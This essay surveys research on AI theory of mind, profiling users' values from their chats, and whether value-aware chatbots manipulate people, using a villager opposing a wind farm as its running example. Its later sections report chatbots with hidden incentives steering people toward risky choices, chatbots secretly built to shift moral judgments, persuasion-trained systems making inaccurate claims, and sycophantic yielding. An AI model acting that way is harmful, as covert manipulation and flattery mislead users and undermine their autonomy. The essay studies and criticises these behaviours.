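Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always chose the expected word in the first two situations, but it struggled in the third unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. When only one player knew the other's job, most of the other 13 models settled on the expected word in about 20–30% of games, compared with about 6% for two players choosing at random. The usual mistake was that the tailor failed to account for how little the surgeon knew.

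The test had only ten scenarios, and no people played it, so we don't know how many would choose "bicycle" in the last situation. A tailor might reasonably prefer "stitches", since it goes with two of the other words.

Even a model that knows what someone believes may fail to use that knowledge when predicting what they will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recognised a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. The model may have been predicting what someone who knew all the facts would do. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Larger models may do much better, but an AI that made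 this mistake in the villager's case might report that she never received the council's letter, then predict that she will accept an offer the letter contained.

### Stories and real people

Critics object that passing these tests does not show that a model can keep track of a real person. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether tests that are valid for people are also valid for language models, whose training data may include similar stories. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026), Sahin, Webb and Frankland looked inside a model as it solved false-belief problems. They found a general mechanism for detecting that a representation no longer matches the world, which would work for an out-of-date photograph as well as for a belief. They leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

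Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* that even the harder tests mostly measure how well a model keeps track of events. They had a program record where everyone was and what they had seen or heard, and gave this record to the model. On one set of household stories, GPT-4o's score rose from 61% to 88%, compared with 83% for people. A model that can reason well about beliefs may therefore score low because it lost track of events, and a high score may show little more than that a model kept track of them.

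The most serious difficulty is that a model of a real person is built from incomplete information, whereas a story contains everything relevant about a fictional character. The villager may have a long history with the council that she doesn't mention, and she might change her mind next week.

One reply is that it doesn't matter how a model reaches its predictions if they are right about the person in question. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested this kind of prediction more directly, using a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors. Opponents differed in how many steps ahead they reasoned, and players had to infer this from the opponents' moves. GPT-5 adapted to each opponent and did better than the human players. It couldn't have relied on remembering a familiar story, because the evidence about each opponent appeared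 only during the game.

This is a good answer to the charge that models only recognise familiar stories, but it doesn't show that they can understand the villager. The opponents were computer algorithms, and the human players had three seconds for each move. Players also saw the result of every round and faced each opponent for 40 rounds, whereas an AI reading a letter gets no feedback unless it asks. To find out whether a system understands real people, researchers have to compare its conclusions with what those people say about themselves.

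### One person, several profiles

In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) made such a comparison. Eighteen people uploaded a total of 79 chat histories with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups. The language model Gemma 3 27B rated each conversation for the ten Schwartz values, from 1 (the opposite of the value) to 5 (a strong expression of it), or marked that there was no evidence. The system then combined the ratings into a separate profile for each relationship.

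The profiles did differ between relationships. Using only the value ratings, the system matched a new conversation to the right relationship 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for guessing. Before seeing their profiles, participants answered questions such as whether they showed more of a certain value towards one person than another. When neutral answers were excluded, participants agreed with the system about the direction of the difference 71.2% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. But the questions covered only the largest differences the system had found for each participant, so agreement on smaller ones would probably be lower.

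The system also illustrates the problem of calibration. The language model gave each rating a confidence score from 0 to 100, and a rating scored 80 counted twice as much as one scored 40. The researchers did not separately check whether ratings with higher confidence scores were right more often.

Participants could immediately explain many of the errors. In one chat, an inside joke about *The Exorcist* looked threatening and religious. In another, the model took a participant's effort to finish a task as concern for his group, when he "just wanted to get things done". A third participant texted his friends but called his father about anything important, so the chats left out most of that relationship.

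Even without such errors, it isn't clear what a single profile of a person would mean. One participant had led one group project and been an ordinary member of another. He showed more interest in power and less benevolence in the project he led than in the other. Averaging the two profiles would describe someone moderately interested in power, which doesn't fit his behaviour in either group. Koo and colleagues do not treat any profile as more authentic than the others.

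Another participant suggested that the values that stayed the same showed who she was, and that the rest varied with how she treated different people. However, a value can also look constant because the model rates everyone highly on it.

The villager might write to the council about consultation and to her sister about the price of her house. She may care about both and tell each reader about the one that reader can do something about, so an AI that saw both messages shouldn't average them or conclude that the letter to the council was a pretext. "In her letter to the council, she objected that nobody was asked" is a safer entry in a profile than "she values fairness", because it is easier to check and doesn't depend on a value label that careful readers might dispute.

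### What a mistake costs

How accurate a profile has to be depends on what someone does with it. Suppose a chatbot guesses that the villager wants a vote and asks, "Would a fair vote settle this for you, or is there something else?" If the guess is wrong, she can say so and has lost only a few seconds, so even a guess that is right only half the time may be worth asking about. The question should leave her room to disagree, since people sometimes defend views they never held.

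Officials who sort a thousand letters can tolerate many errors if the errors affect each group of writers at the same rate. Suppose 600 writers mainly want to be consulted and 400 are mainly worried about house prices. A system that mislabels 20% of each group will count 560 letters about consultation, close to the true 600. A system that mislabels 20% of the consultation letters and none of the others is more accurate overall (88% against 80%), but it will count only 480, and the officials will wrongly report that most people were worried about house prices. For this use, they need to know whether the errors favour one group as well as how many there are.

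The model has to be much more reliable when the chatbot adapts silently. Suppose the chatbot decides that the villager's real worry is her house and, without telling her, starts to emphasise price guarantees and leave out her right to challenge the decision. If it is wrong, she can't correct it, because she doesn't know what it has assumed or left out. She may also ask about price guarantees because the chatbot keeps bringing them up, and it could treat her questions as confirmation. If adapting to her also made the chatbot more persuasive, the mistake would do more harm.

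Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a silent mistake is 20 times as bad for her as an unnecessary question. The chatbot should then ask unless its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 20. A profile that is completely right only half the time is far too unreliable for the chatbot to skip the question. Unstable scores are another problem. Krzemińska and colleagues point out that a system that adapts to them may change its behaviour when nothing about the user has changed.

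Being open about the profile also has a drawback. Krzemińska and colleagues cite research in which people who knew a system was analysing them stopped writing spontaneously and adjusted their style to suit it. The villager might likewise write whatever she thinks will make the chatbot take her seriously. Her profile would then be a less accurate record of her private motives, but she would have more say over what it contained.

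## Manipulation, and whether knowing a person's values makes it easier

An AI system has inferred from the villager's letter that she cares about consent, and it now argues for the wind farm in those terms: "People on low-lying coasts never agreed to have their homes flooded. If your village turns down clean energy, it adds to a risk that nobody asked them about." This is *moral reframing*, arguing for a position in terms of moral values the listener already holds. It can be a courtesy, since there is little point in giving her reasons she doesn't recognise, but a developer can also use it to make her less wary.

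Whether it counts as manipulation seems to depend on more than the words. The system may or may not tell her what it is doing, believe its own argument, or serve her aims. It isn't clear that a chatbot believes anything, but we can ask whether it would defend the argument to a neutral judge. It might not, because one wind farm makes almost no difference to sea levels. These are four versions of the case:

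| Version | Tells her what it is doing | Would defend the argument to a neutral judge | Serves her aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparring partner | Yes | Yes | Yes, she asked for the best case against her view |
| Undercover advocate | No | Yes | No, the developer pays for it |
| Open advocate | Yes, except for its doubts about the argument | No | No, the developer pays for it |
| Well-meaning trickster | No | No | Yes, it expects the turbines to pay for a village school she wants |

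### Hidden influence

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions that exploits their weaknesses. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) draws on their work and describes the core of manipulation as covertly pursuing an aim that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect.

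On this account the undercover advocate is manipulating the villager, because she would probably be warier of its argument if she knew who was paying. The well-meaning trickster is also manipulating her, even though it has her interests at heart. The sparring partner is not manipulating her. The open advocate is harder to classify, since it hides only its low opinion of the argument.

It is unclear how much a persuader has to reveal. A friend who knows that the villager cares about consent might bring up the flooded coast without telling her that he chose the example because it would appeal to her. If that makes him a manipulator, almost everyone with any tact is one too. A defender of the account can reply that the villager could easily guess why he chose the example, and that he would tell her if she asked.

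The more serious problem is that people can manipulate each other openly. A neighbour says to the villager, "After all I did when your husband was ill, you'd do this to me?" She knows exactly what he is doing and thinks it unfair, but she withdraws her letter anyway. Although he has hidden nothing, his guilt trip seems like a clear case of manipulation.

### Influence that bypasses reason

Another account holds that manipulation works by bypassing a person's reasoning. Clear examples would be a subliminal image, or a chatbot that keeps her talking until three in the morning and then asks her to sign something.

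None of the four versions clearly counts as manipulation on this account, because each gives her an argument she can examine. For example, she could look up how much one wind farm affects sea levels. That seems too lenient on the trickster, which hopes she won't check.

A counterexample is a developer who manipulates her through her reasoning. He sends her accurate figures showing that 80% of the region voted for more wind power, but leaves out that the ballot promised to keep turbines two kilometres from any home, and hers is closer than that. The manipulation works because she reasons well from the figures he gave her to the conclusion that people consented to this project.

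The account may also count too many appeals as manipulation. If Haidt is right that quick intuitions produce most moral judgments, nearly every effective moral appeal bypasses reasoning, including a photograph of a flooded kitchen. But the photograph may help the villager take in something that matters. We could count fitting emotional responses as part of reason, but then we need to say which emotions are fitting.

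### Trickery

The philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 account does this. A belief can be false, a desire can ignore the person's best reasons, and an emotion can be out of proportion. Noggle says that to manipulate someone is to try to make them go wrong in one of these ways. In his original version, the influencer's own standards determine what counts as going wrong, so a person who sincerely passes on a mistake is not manipulating anybody.

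The open advocate and the trickster both count as manipulators, since they try to give the villager a belief, or a feeling of guilt, that they themselves would not defend. The undercover advocate would defend its argument, so the argument itself is not a trick. But if it poses as a neutral adviser, it gives her a false belief about whom she is talking to. The account therefore explains why hiding something is manipulative in some cases and tactful in others. The neighbour's guilt trip also counts as manipulation on this account, provided he knows that she doesn't owe him her silence.

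Pressure is a counterexample. A chatbot might bring up the wind farm whenever the villager asks for a recipe, until she withdraws her letter to get some peace. She has no false beliefs, her irritation is reasonable, and giving in may be sensible. Many people would still call this manipulative, while others would say it is wrong in a different way, more like mild coercion.

I suspect the harder problem for AI systems is that the definition depends on what the influencer thinks. A company could train a chatbot by rewarding it whenever an opponent changes her mind. The chatbot might learn to make misleading arguments even though nobody at the company wanted her to believe anything false. But if we drop the requirement of intent, an honest adviser who makes a mistake counts as a manipulator. A possible compromise is to ask whether the training rewarded persuasion without regard to truth.

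Serving the person's aims doesn't excuse manipulation on any of these accounts, though it may make it less bad. Shen and colleagues identify manipulation by looking for hidden influence, exploited vulnerabilities and targeting of the individual, but they don't require all three. They judge separately how wrong it is, by asking who benefits, how vulnerable the person is, whether she can undo the result, and who has more power.

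Tailoring an argument to someone's values doesn't by itself make it manipulation either, since the sparring partner does this too, at her request. But knowing her values might make a manipulator more effective, and experiments can test that.

### How much does it help to know the person?

The largest test so far is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

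The researchers tested three kinds of *personalisation*, or adapting what a system says to information about the user. In the simplest, the model received the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it. In another, they trained models on conversations that included this information along with details such as age, education and political party. In the last, a second model used the same information to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive, and the system sent that one.

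The accepted version by Hackenburg and colleagues reports these average effects:

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, all methods together | +0.43 |
| Sending the draft reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.32 |
| The same, for companies' finished models such as GPT-4.5 | +0.63 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 |
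| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Telling the model to use moral reframing | −0.78 |

Without personalisation, a conversation moved people by about 8.5 points, so personalisation made it only about 5% more effective. No personalisation method in any of the studies added more than a point. *Post-training*, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, could matter far more. The two versions of GPT-4o are of similar size and differ mainly in their post-training. But one post-training method, picking the most persuasive draft, added only 0.63 points when applied to companies' finished models, close to the figure for personalisation.

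Personalisation may help so little because it can only work if people differ in which messages persuade them most. Suppose a developer has two messages to choose from. If message A moves everyone by 8 points and message B moves everyone by 6, he should send A to everyone, and knowing who they are doesn't help him. If half the village moves by 10 points for A and 6 for B, and the other half does the reverse, sending everyone the same message gains 8 points on average, while matching messages to people gains 10. Hackenburg and colleagues think their results support theories that people respond to messages in much the same way.

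That may be less true outside politics, or for people with unusual reasons. Personalisation can also affect a few people a lot even when the average effect is small. The researchers point out that 0.43 points could matter to a campaign that talks to millions of voters.

### Arguing from the listener's own values

The moral-reframing result is the most relevant to the villager. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. One told the model to connect its position with the listener's core moral values, while a plain prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The plain prompt moved people by 8.34 points, and moral reframing moved them by 0.78 points less. Moral reframing did worse in all four sets of conversations, by 0.53, 0.25, 0.77 and 1.82 points, although only the last gap was clear on its own.

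Moral reframing still changed minds, but chatbots were more persuasive when they chose their own approach. One reason may be that the reframing chatbots gave fewer facts. In the third experiment, they made about two checkable claims per conversation, compared with about four under the plain prompt and about 22 under the prompt that asked for evidence. Across all the prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, making two fewer claims would explain roughly 0.7 points of the 1.8-point difference.

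This is weaker evidence against moral reframing than it looks. The personal information the researchers collected did not include a measure of moral values, so the models had to guess those values from the conversation or from details such as a person's politics. A clumsy appeal to a value the listener doesn't hold could easily be less persuasive than no moral appeal. The 0.43 points for personalisation is an average over all eight strategies. Neither figure measures how persuasive a system is when it has correctly identified someone's moral premise and argues from it.

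The most persuasive strategy also made claims less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, checkers rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. In the conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, against 16% on average. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of the strategy, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

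This is close to the problem case for Noggle's account. A villager could leave such a conversation with several false beliefs that nobody intended to give her, and the chatbot would not have needed to know anything about her values.

### Why earlier evidence looked better for tailoring

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring. It reports two experiments in the United States, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on teachers' political and social views in the classroom. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's position. One group read a generic message, and another read a message tailored to their demographic and political characteristics. A third group debated the model for six turns, and the last had a *motivational interview*, in which the model asked questions to draw out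 people's own reasons for changing their minds.

Most of these approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The tailored message did no better than the generic one, and the motivational interview often had the smallest effect. But the experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they would have missed a gain of 0.43 points. The results are therefore consistent with those of Hackenburg and colleagues.

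Tailoring may also have failed here because the tailored messages made largely the same arguments as the generic ones. Argyle and colleagues found this by having a model summarise the core argument of every message in one sentence, then comparing the summaries. They wanted the arguments to be similar so that they could isolate the effect of customisation, but the similarity means that GPT-4 was mostly presenting one case in different ways. The equivalent for the villager would be a letter that mentions her age and village, then gives the usual arguments about clean energy without mentioning consent.

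Shen and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which tailoring messages to people's psychological traits did make them more persuasive. In one, 192 people read five speeches by ChatGPT in favour of climate action, each written to appeal to a different moral foundation. They divided 100 points between the speeches according to how persuasive they found them. People who cared more about fairness, loyalty or authority gave more points to the speech that appealed to that foundation. The study found no such pattern for care or sanctity.

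These results may differ from the later ones partly because the participants judged speeches, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's view of climate policy changed. The villager could agree that the argument about flooded coasts is the best of five arguments for the wind farm and still oppose the wind farm. In a follow-up with 320 people, each participant read only one speech, appealing to either fairness or loyalty. They found the speech more effective if it suited their politics, but were not clearly willing to donate more.

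Most of the 2024 experiments also compared a message that matched the reader with one that didn't, and a mismatched message is easy to beat. If a matched message scores 7 out of 10, a plain one 6.8 and a mismatched one 5, the matched message beats the mismatched one by 2 points but the plain one by only 0.2. Argyle and colleagues made the harder comparison, between matched and plain messages.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the last of the 2024 experiments compared tailored advertisements with generic ones. People who saw a personality-matched advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one. The difference for sneakers was too small to be clear. Perhaps tailoring works better for a holiday than for immigration because most people don't already have a firm opinion about Rome. The 2024 researchers also measured participants'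 personalities, which may be more useful to a persuader than age and party.

### Shifting people's morals without knowing them

A chatbot can change what people think is right without any model of the individual. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, the participants discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued from moral rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing a bystander. The other was utilitarian and argued for whatever would produce the most well-being overall. Two weeks after that, the participants judged the dilemmas again on their own.

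The researchers scored each person's attachment to rules and to consequences separately, using a method called *process dissociation*. In its standard form, the method relies on pairs of dilemmas. In one member of the pair, a harmful act prevents a much greater harm, and in the other it achieves little. Someone who cares only about consequences rejects the act only when it achieves little, while someone who follows a rule against harm rejects it both times. If a person rejects the act in 9 out of 10 cases where it achieves little, and 6 out of 10 where it prevents something worse, her scores are:

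- Consequences: 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3
- Rules: 0.6 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.86

The second calculation takes 30% of her judgments as decided by consequences and measures how often she follows the rule in the rest. One score can therefore rise without the other falling.

That is what happened. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot became more attached to rules but no less concerned with consequences, and the utilitarian chatbot had the opposite effect. These are the differences between the two groups, in standard deviations:

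| Score | Straight after the discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to rules | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Attachment to consequences | 0.98 | 0.73 |

By convention, differences of 0.8 or more are large and differences around 0.5 are medium. Each chatbot argued from the same principles with each person, whatever that person's earlier views.

The experiment had no control group with a neutral chatbot or with no chatbot, so we can't tell how far either group would have moved anyway. Because the researchers assigned people at random, we can still attribute the difference between the groups to the chatbots. The dilemmas were also the same each time, so some participants may have remembered what the chatbot said about them. However, Lyu and colleagues report that in a second experiment the shifts carried over to people's views on public policies.

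In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly designed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that made neutral conversation. The first chatbot was given only the scenario and the person's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below.

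Ratings that began high fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings that began low rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts that people had discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

The chatbot was pushing extreme ratings towards the middle, where they tend to drift anyway, so it may not have caused the change. The ratings for the neutral conversations are a poor check on this because they started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but the sample is small, and only 26 people contributed to the result for strictness.

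They also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because participants rated both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. That doesn't quite follow, since a person can notice that someone is trying to persuade her and still like him. On the hidden-influence account, the attempt was still manipulation during the conversation, because the chatbot never told people its purpose.

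### When the chatbot gives way instead

A chatbot that knows a person's values could also use them to please her instead of trying to change her. *Sycophancy* is a system's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It might help a company keep its customers, and it could make the villager more certain of her view without giving her better reasons for it.

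Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested whether personalisation makes sycophancy worse. They gave nine language models the same messages with and without an invented user profile, with details such as age, job and personality. Another model then compared the two replies. If the profile made no difference, that model should favour the reply written with it 50% of the time on any given quality.

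When users asked for personal advice, the reply written with a profile was more emotionally supportive than the one written without it 66% of the time and more hedged 70% of the time, but more accepting of how the user had framed the problem only 27% of the time. The models used the profile to suggest that the user might be looking at the problem the wrong way. When users asked whether they had behaved badly, profiles again made the replies warmer but did not change how much the models blamed them.

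The profiles had a worse effect in debates. After a user agreed or disagreed with a model's argument, 70% of the time the model's reply was more open to the user's position if it was written with a profile than without one. In a follow-up with one model, adding only demographic details also had this effect, but adding irrelevant text of the same length as the profile did not. So the chatbot might answer the villager frankly if she asked how to approach the council, but give in too easily if she argued with it about wind farms.

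A model can be open without giving in, so Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates in which a second model played the user. Knowing the user's profile did not by itself make the first model abandon its position significantly more often. The first model did so more often only when the simulated user also based her rebuttals on personal experience, so the arguments had changed as well as the model's knowledge of the user.

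All these tests used simulated users and a small model as the judge. Kelley and Riedl point out that real people might mistake warmth for agreement. If a chatbot tells the villager how painful it must be to be ignored, she may think it shares her view of the council, even if it questions that view in the next paragraph.

### Hidden incentives, and predicting who will change their mind

Shen and colleagues came closest to testing the undercover advocate. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, who each picked an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with GPT-4o. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive, which could be harmful, such as getting the person to invest more, even in risky products, or prosocial, serving the person's well-being. Some versions of the model also had a profile of the participant. Participants rated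 a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and learned about the incentive at the end.

The researchers first tested four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion in text. Of their nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was related to how much people's beliefs had changed, and only weakly, with a correlation of 0.14. A conversation can be full of manipulative language and not change a person's mind, or change it without any obvious tactics, so software that flags manipulative wording could miss the conversations that have the most effect.

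Four language models then read each conversation and predicted the person's final rating, given her first one. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. At 0.46, the predictions account for about a fifth of the variation in actual change (0.46² ≈ 0.21). On average, the models were wrong by 14 to 17 points.

Giving the models the participant's profile, including demographics and personality scores, did not reliably help. The correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42 for DeepSeek-V3.1, fell slightly for GPT-4o and Llama, and stayed the same for Gemini. What participants said in a short conversation was therefore more useful than their profiles.

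Even the models' modest success at prediction may overstate what a manipulator could do, because the models read the whole conversation, including the participant's replies. A reply such as "I hadn't thought of that" partly reveals the outcome they are meant to predict. A developer choosing between an appeal to consent and an offer to guarantee house prices has to predict the villager's reaction before she replies.

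A manipulator may not need to know a person's values. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on financial and emotional decisions in which a chatbot with a hidden aim steered people towards harmful options. It was almost as effective without explicit psychological strategies as with them. If that holds generally, keeping personal profiles away from chatbots would do little to protect people from one with a hidden aim.

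### What these experiments leave open

None of these experiments tested the case this section began with. To test it, a system would have to infer a person's moral premise, check with her that it was right, and then argue from either that premise or a generic one, and researchers would have to measure whether she changed her mind. Without such a test, a weak effect of tailoring could mean that knowing a person's values does little to help persuade her, or that the systems were wrong about what people valued.

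The experiments also mostly tested arguments, but a manipulator can use other methods. Someone who knows the villager fears that her house price will fall could time an offer for the week she gets the house valued. AI agents can also influence beliefs through their actions. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give simulated characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms, and GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks.

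The models that talked to people in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be better at using what they know about someone. Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes topics such as self-harm, so their results may not apply to people in crisis, who are perhaps the easiest to exploit.

Long relationships are the largest gap. Most of the participants had one or two short conversations with a stranger, and Argyle and colleagues say it is unclear what repeated or longer exposure would do. We can make a rough guess from the figures of Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Suppose the villager discusses the wind farm with a chatbot every week, personalisation adds 0.43 points each time, and this extra effect fades at the same rate. About 80% of it would then survive from one week to the next, and the total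 would level off at around:

0.43 / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 2 points

That is still small, but the calculation assumes that the fiftieth conversation works like the first. By then she may trust the chatbot as she would a friend and no longer check what it tells her. It may have learned which arguments she gives in to and at what time of night, which is far more than the participants' profiles contained. But she may also have got used to its habits and become harder to persuade. An experiment would have to follow people for months to find out which matters more.

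## Systems meant to help people examine their own moral assumptions

A chatbot that has identified the villager's concern for consent could also help her examine it, for example by asking whether she would accept a vote that went against her. She may see from the question that her principle won't always give her the result she wants, without the chatbot telling her what to believe.

*Support* here means helping a person see, test and revise their own premises. The villager might first state her premise, for example "the council must ask people before it builds near them". She could then test it on a new bus shelter, decide that it needs no consultation, and revise the premise to cover only large projects.

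A chatbot that simply agrees with the villager and tells her that the council has treated her disgracefully may comfort her, but it leaves her premise unexamined. A designer who believes in clean energy could instead build a chatbot that steers her, by always asking opponents about flooded coasts and never about noise. She might end up with a better opinion, but she would have weighed only the considerations the designer picked. One way to check for steering is to compare how the chatbot treats each side. If it asks opponents hard questions about the climate, it should ask supporters equally hard ones about noise.

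Researchers can't measure support by counting how many people change their minds, because a person may examine her premise carefully and keep it. A chatbot can also give people facts while supporting their reflection. If the council did write to the villager, but at her old address, the chatbot should tell her and say where she can check.

### Being told and being shown

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) ask how people can learn from artificial moral advisers. In their opening example, Rahij notices that it is raining. If he tells Sonja and she takes his word for it, she defers to him. If he points at the window and she looks for herself, he has inspired her to find out.

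Whether someone takes a system's word for a conclusion or works it out herself matters if the system turns out to be unreliable. Suppose the villager comes to believe, after talking to a chatbot, that her principle also protects the next valley, and she later learns that the developer runs the chatbot. She has lost her reason to believe this if she just took the chatbot's word for it. But if a question from the chatbot led her to work it out, she still has her reason, and she probably understands the principle well enough to apply it when the council wants to close the school.

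A speaker can even inspire someone by accident. In another of the paper's examples, Rahij always jokes that Sonja has botched her statistics, and one day the joke prompts her to find a real mistake. So a chatbot can ask a useful question without being a moral expert. But inspiration works only for things a person can check for herself. The villager can't check a climate model, so she has to defer to someone on such facts.

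Deferring on moral questions may also lead to *moral deskilling*, the loss of moral skill through lack of practice, much as drivers who always follow a navigation app may never learn the way. Landes and colleagues argue that someone who only follows an adviser's instructions will reason no better once the adviser is gone. They want designers to build "inspiration machines" instead of "authority machines", but they recognise that phrasing advice as a question isn't enough. A question such as "Are you sure you want to order steak?" can work as an instruction. Users can also treat a flat assertion as something to argue with.

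Three designs try to help people examine their values in different ways:

| Design | What it works from | What the villager would get | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic assistant | What she says in the conversation | Questions about her reasons | She stops questioning herself |
| Personalised model | A record of her past words and choices | A description of the values her record suggests | It ties her to her past values |
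| Visible profile | The chatbot's current guesses about her | A display she can correct | She believes the display because it looks authoritative |

### Questions without a verdict

The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed the Socratic assistant in 2020. As Landes and colleagues describe it, the assistant would check the facts behind a person's judgment, ask what she means by vague words, and point out contradictions and biases. It could advise her on how to carry out her decision, but it would not tell her what to decide.

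Suppose the villager tells the assistant that the wind farm is wrong because nobody was asked. The assistant asks whether "asked" means a letter, a meeting or a vote. She says a vote, so it asks whether the whole region should vote, since the whole region will use the electricity. She says no, only the people who have to live beside the turbines. Then it asks whether people living beside a planned flood wall could refuse it and leave the town downstream to flood. She says they could not, because lives would be at risk. Her premise now has an exception that she hadn't noticed, and she may wonder whether that exception applies to climate change. The flood-wall question is fair, but it leads towards the case for clean energy, so an assistant that asked only questions like this would be steering her.

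Lara and Deckers meant the design to avoid deskilling by having the user do the reasoning. But the assistant thought of the flood wall for her, which was arguably the hardest part. If she relies on it for counterexamples, she may stop looking for her own. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes a related doubt from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks it is easier to act as if one were more intelligent by using AI than to become more intelligent.

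A defender can reply that students learn to ask good questions partly by hearing them. Researchers could test this by letting people use such an assistant for a few months, taking it away, and seeing whether they then find more counterexamples than people who never had it. None of the studies in this section did that.

People may also dislike being questioned. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, notes that the people Socrates questioned were often tense and hostile. He concedes that the assistant would suit only people who already have some wish to examine their lives.

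Lara wants the assistant to be neutral between moral theories and to require only consistency, clear concepts and accurate facts. It would help the user imagine how other people see the situation but would not tell her to care about them. To avoid influencing her emotions, it would have no human or animal form and would not imitate her moods. Companion chatbots do roughly the opposite. Volkman and Gabriels (2023) point out in *AI Moral Enhancement* that one of the proposed functions, checking whether a judgment is ethically plausible, already hints at moral content.

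A chatbot may influence people's values even when it isn't arguing for anything. Teng and colleagues' chatbot changed moral judgments in conversations of five minutes each, but it was meant to. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults wrote advice about other people's dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers introduced as a thinking partner, and the rest read a fixed AI-written response. The conversations temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards a personal focus, which in Schwartz's theory means values such as self-direction and achievement. After such a conversation, the villager might care a little more about having her own say and a little less about fair shares between villages.

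The Socratic assistant is still a proposal. In Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023), the philosopher Jon Rueda said that nobody had developed it commercially. In 2021, Lara worried that virtual assistants understood too little of what people mean to hold such a conversation. Language models have largely removed that obstacle. Anyone can now tell a chatbot to ask questions and withhold advice, but we lack evidence that this helps.

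The closest test is *Reflecti-Mate* (2026), in which people wrote down their thoughts about an important life decision and then talked to a reflection assistant. One version kept a profile of the person's thinking and used it to choose between opening a new line of thought and going deeper into an existing one. The other used the same language model for the same aims but kept no profile. The researchers asked participants how well the assistant had deepened their reflections, which is much easier to measure than whether anyone had spotted a bad premise.

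*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) suggests a better way to test this. The researchers measured the values of 121 people and prepared AI replies to eight dilemmas. For each dilemma, they paired each of the two possible decisions with each of the two conflicting values, so a reply could recommend the decision a person would have made anyway, but for a reason she doesn't share. Researchers could use such replies to test whether people who have practised with a Socratic assistant are better at noticing a reason they reject.

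### A mirror made from her own record

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) think questions are not enough, because people often don't know their own values and have to infer them from what they have done. They propose iSAGE, a language model further trained on a record of the user's life. Users would choose what to include, such as their reflections on moral questions, social media posts, emails and spending. The model would describe the values it inferred, with its reasoning and an estimate of its confidence. It would also point out where users' conduct departs from their stated values and how their priorities have changed.

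If the villager asked it about the wind farm, it might reply that someone with her record tends to value having a say over saving money and would probably oppose the project. It could cite her letter about the school closure, and might add that she once signed a petition for a bypass through the next valley, where nobody had asked the residents either. She could answer that she hadn't known that, or that she had never thought about those residents, and she would learn something about her principle from either answer.

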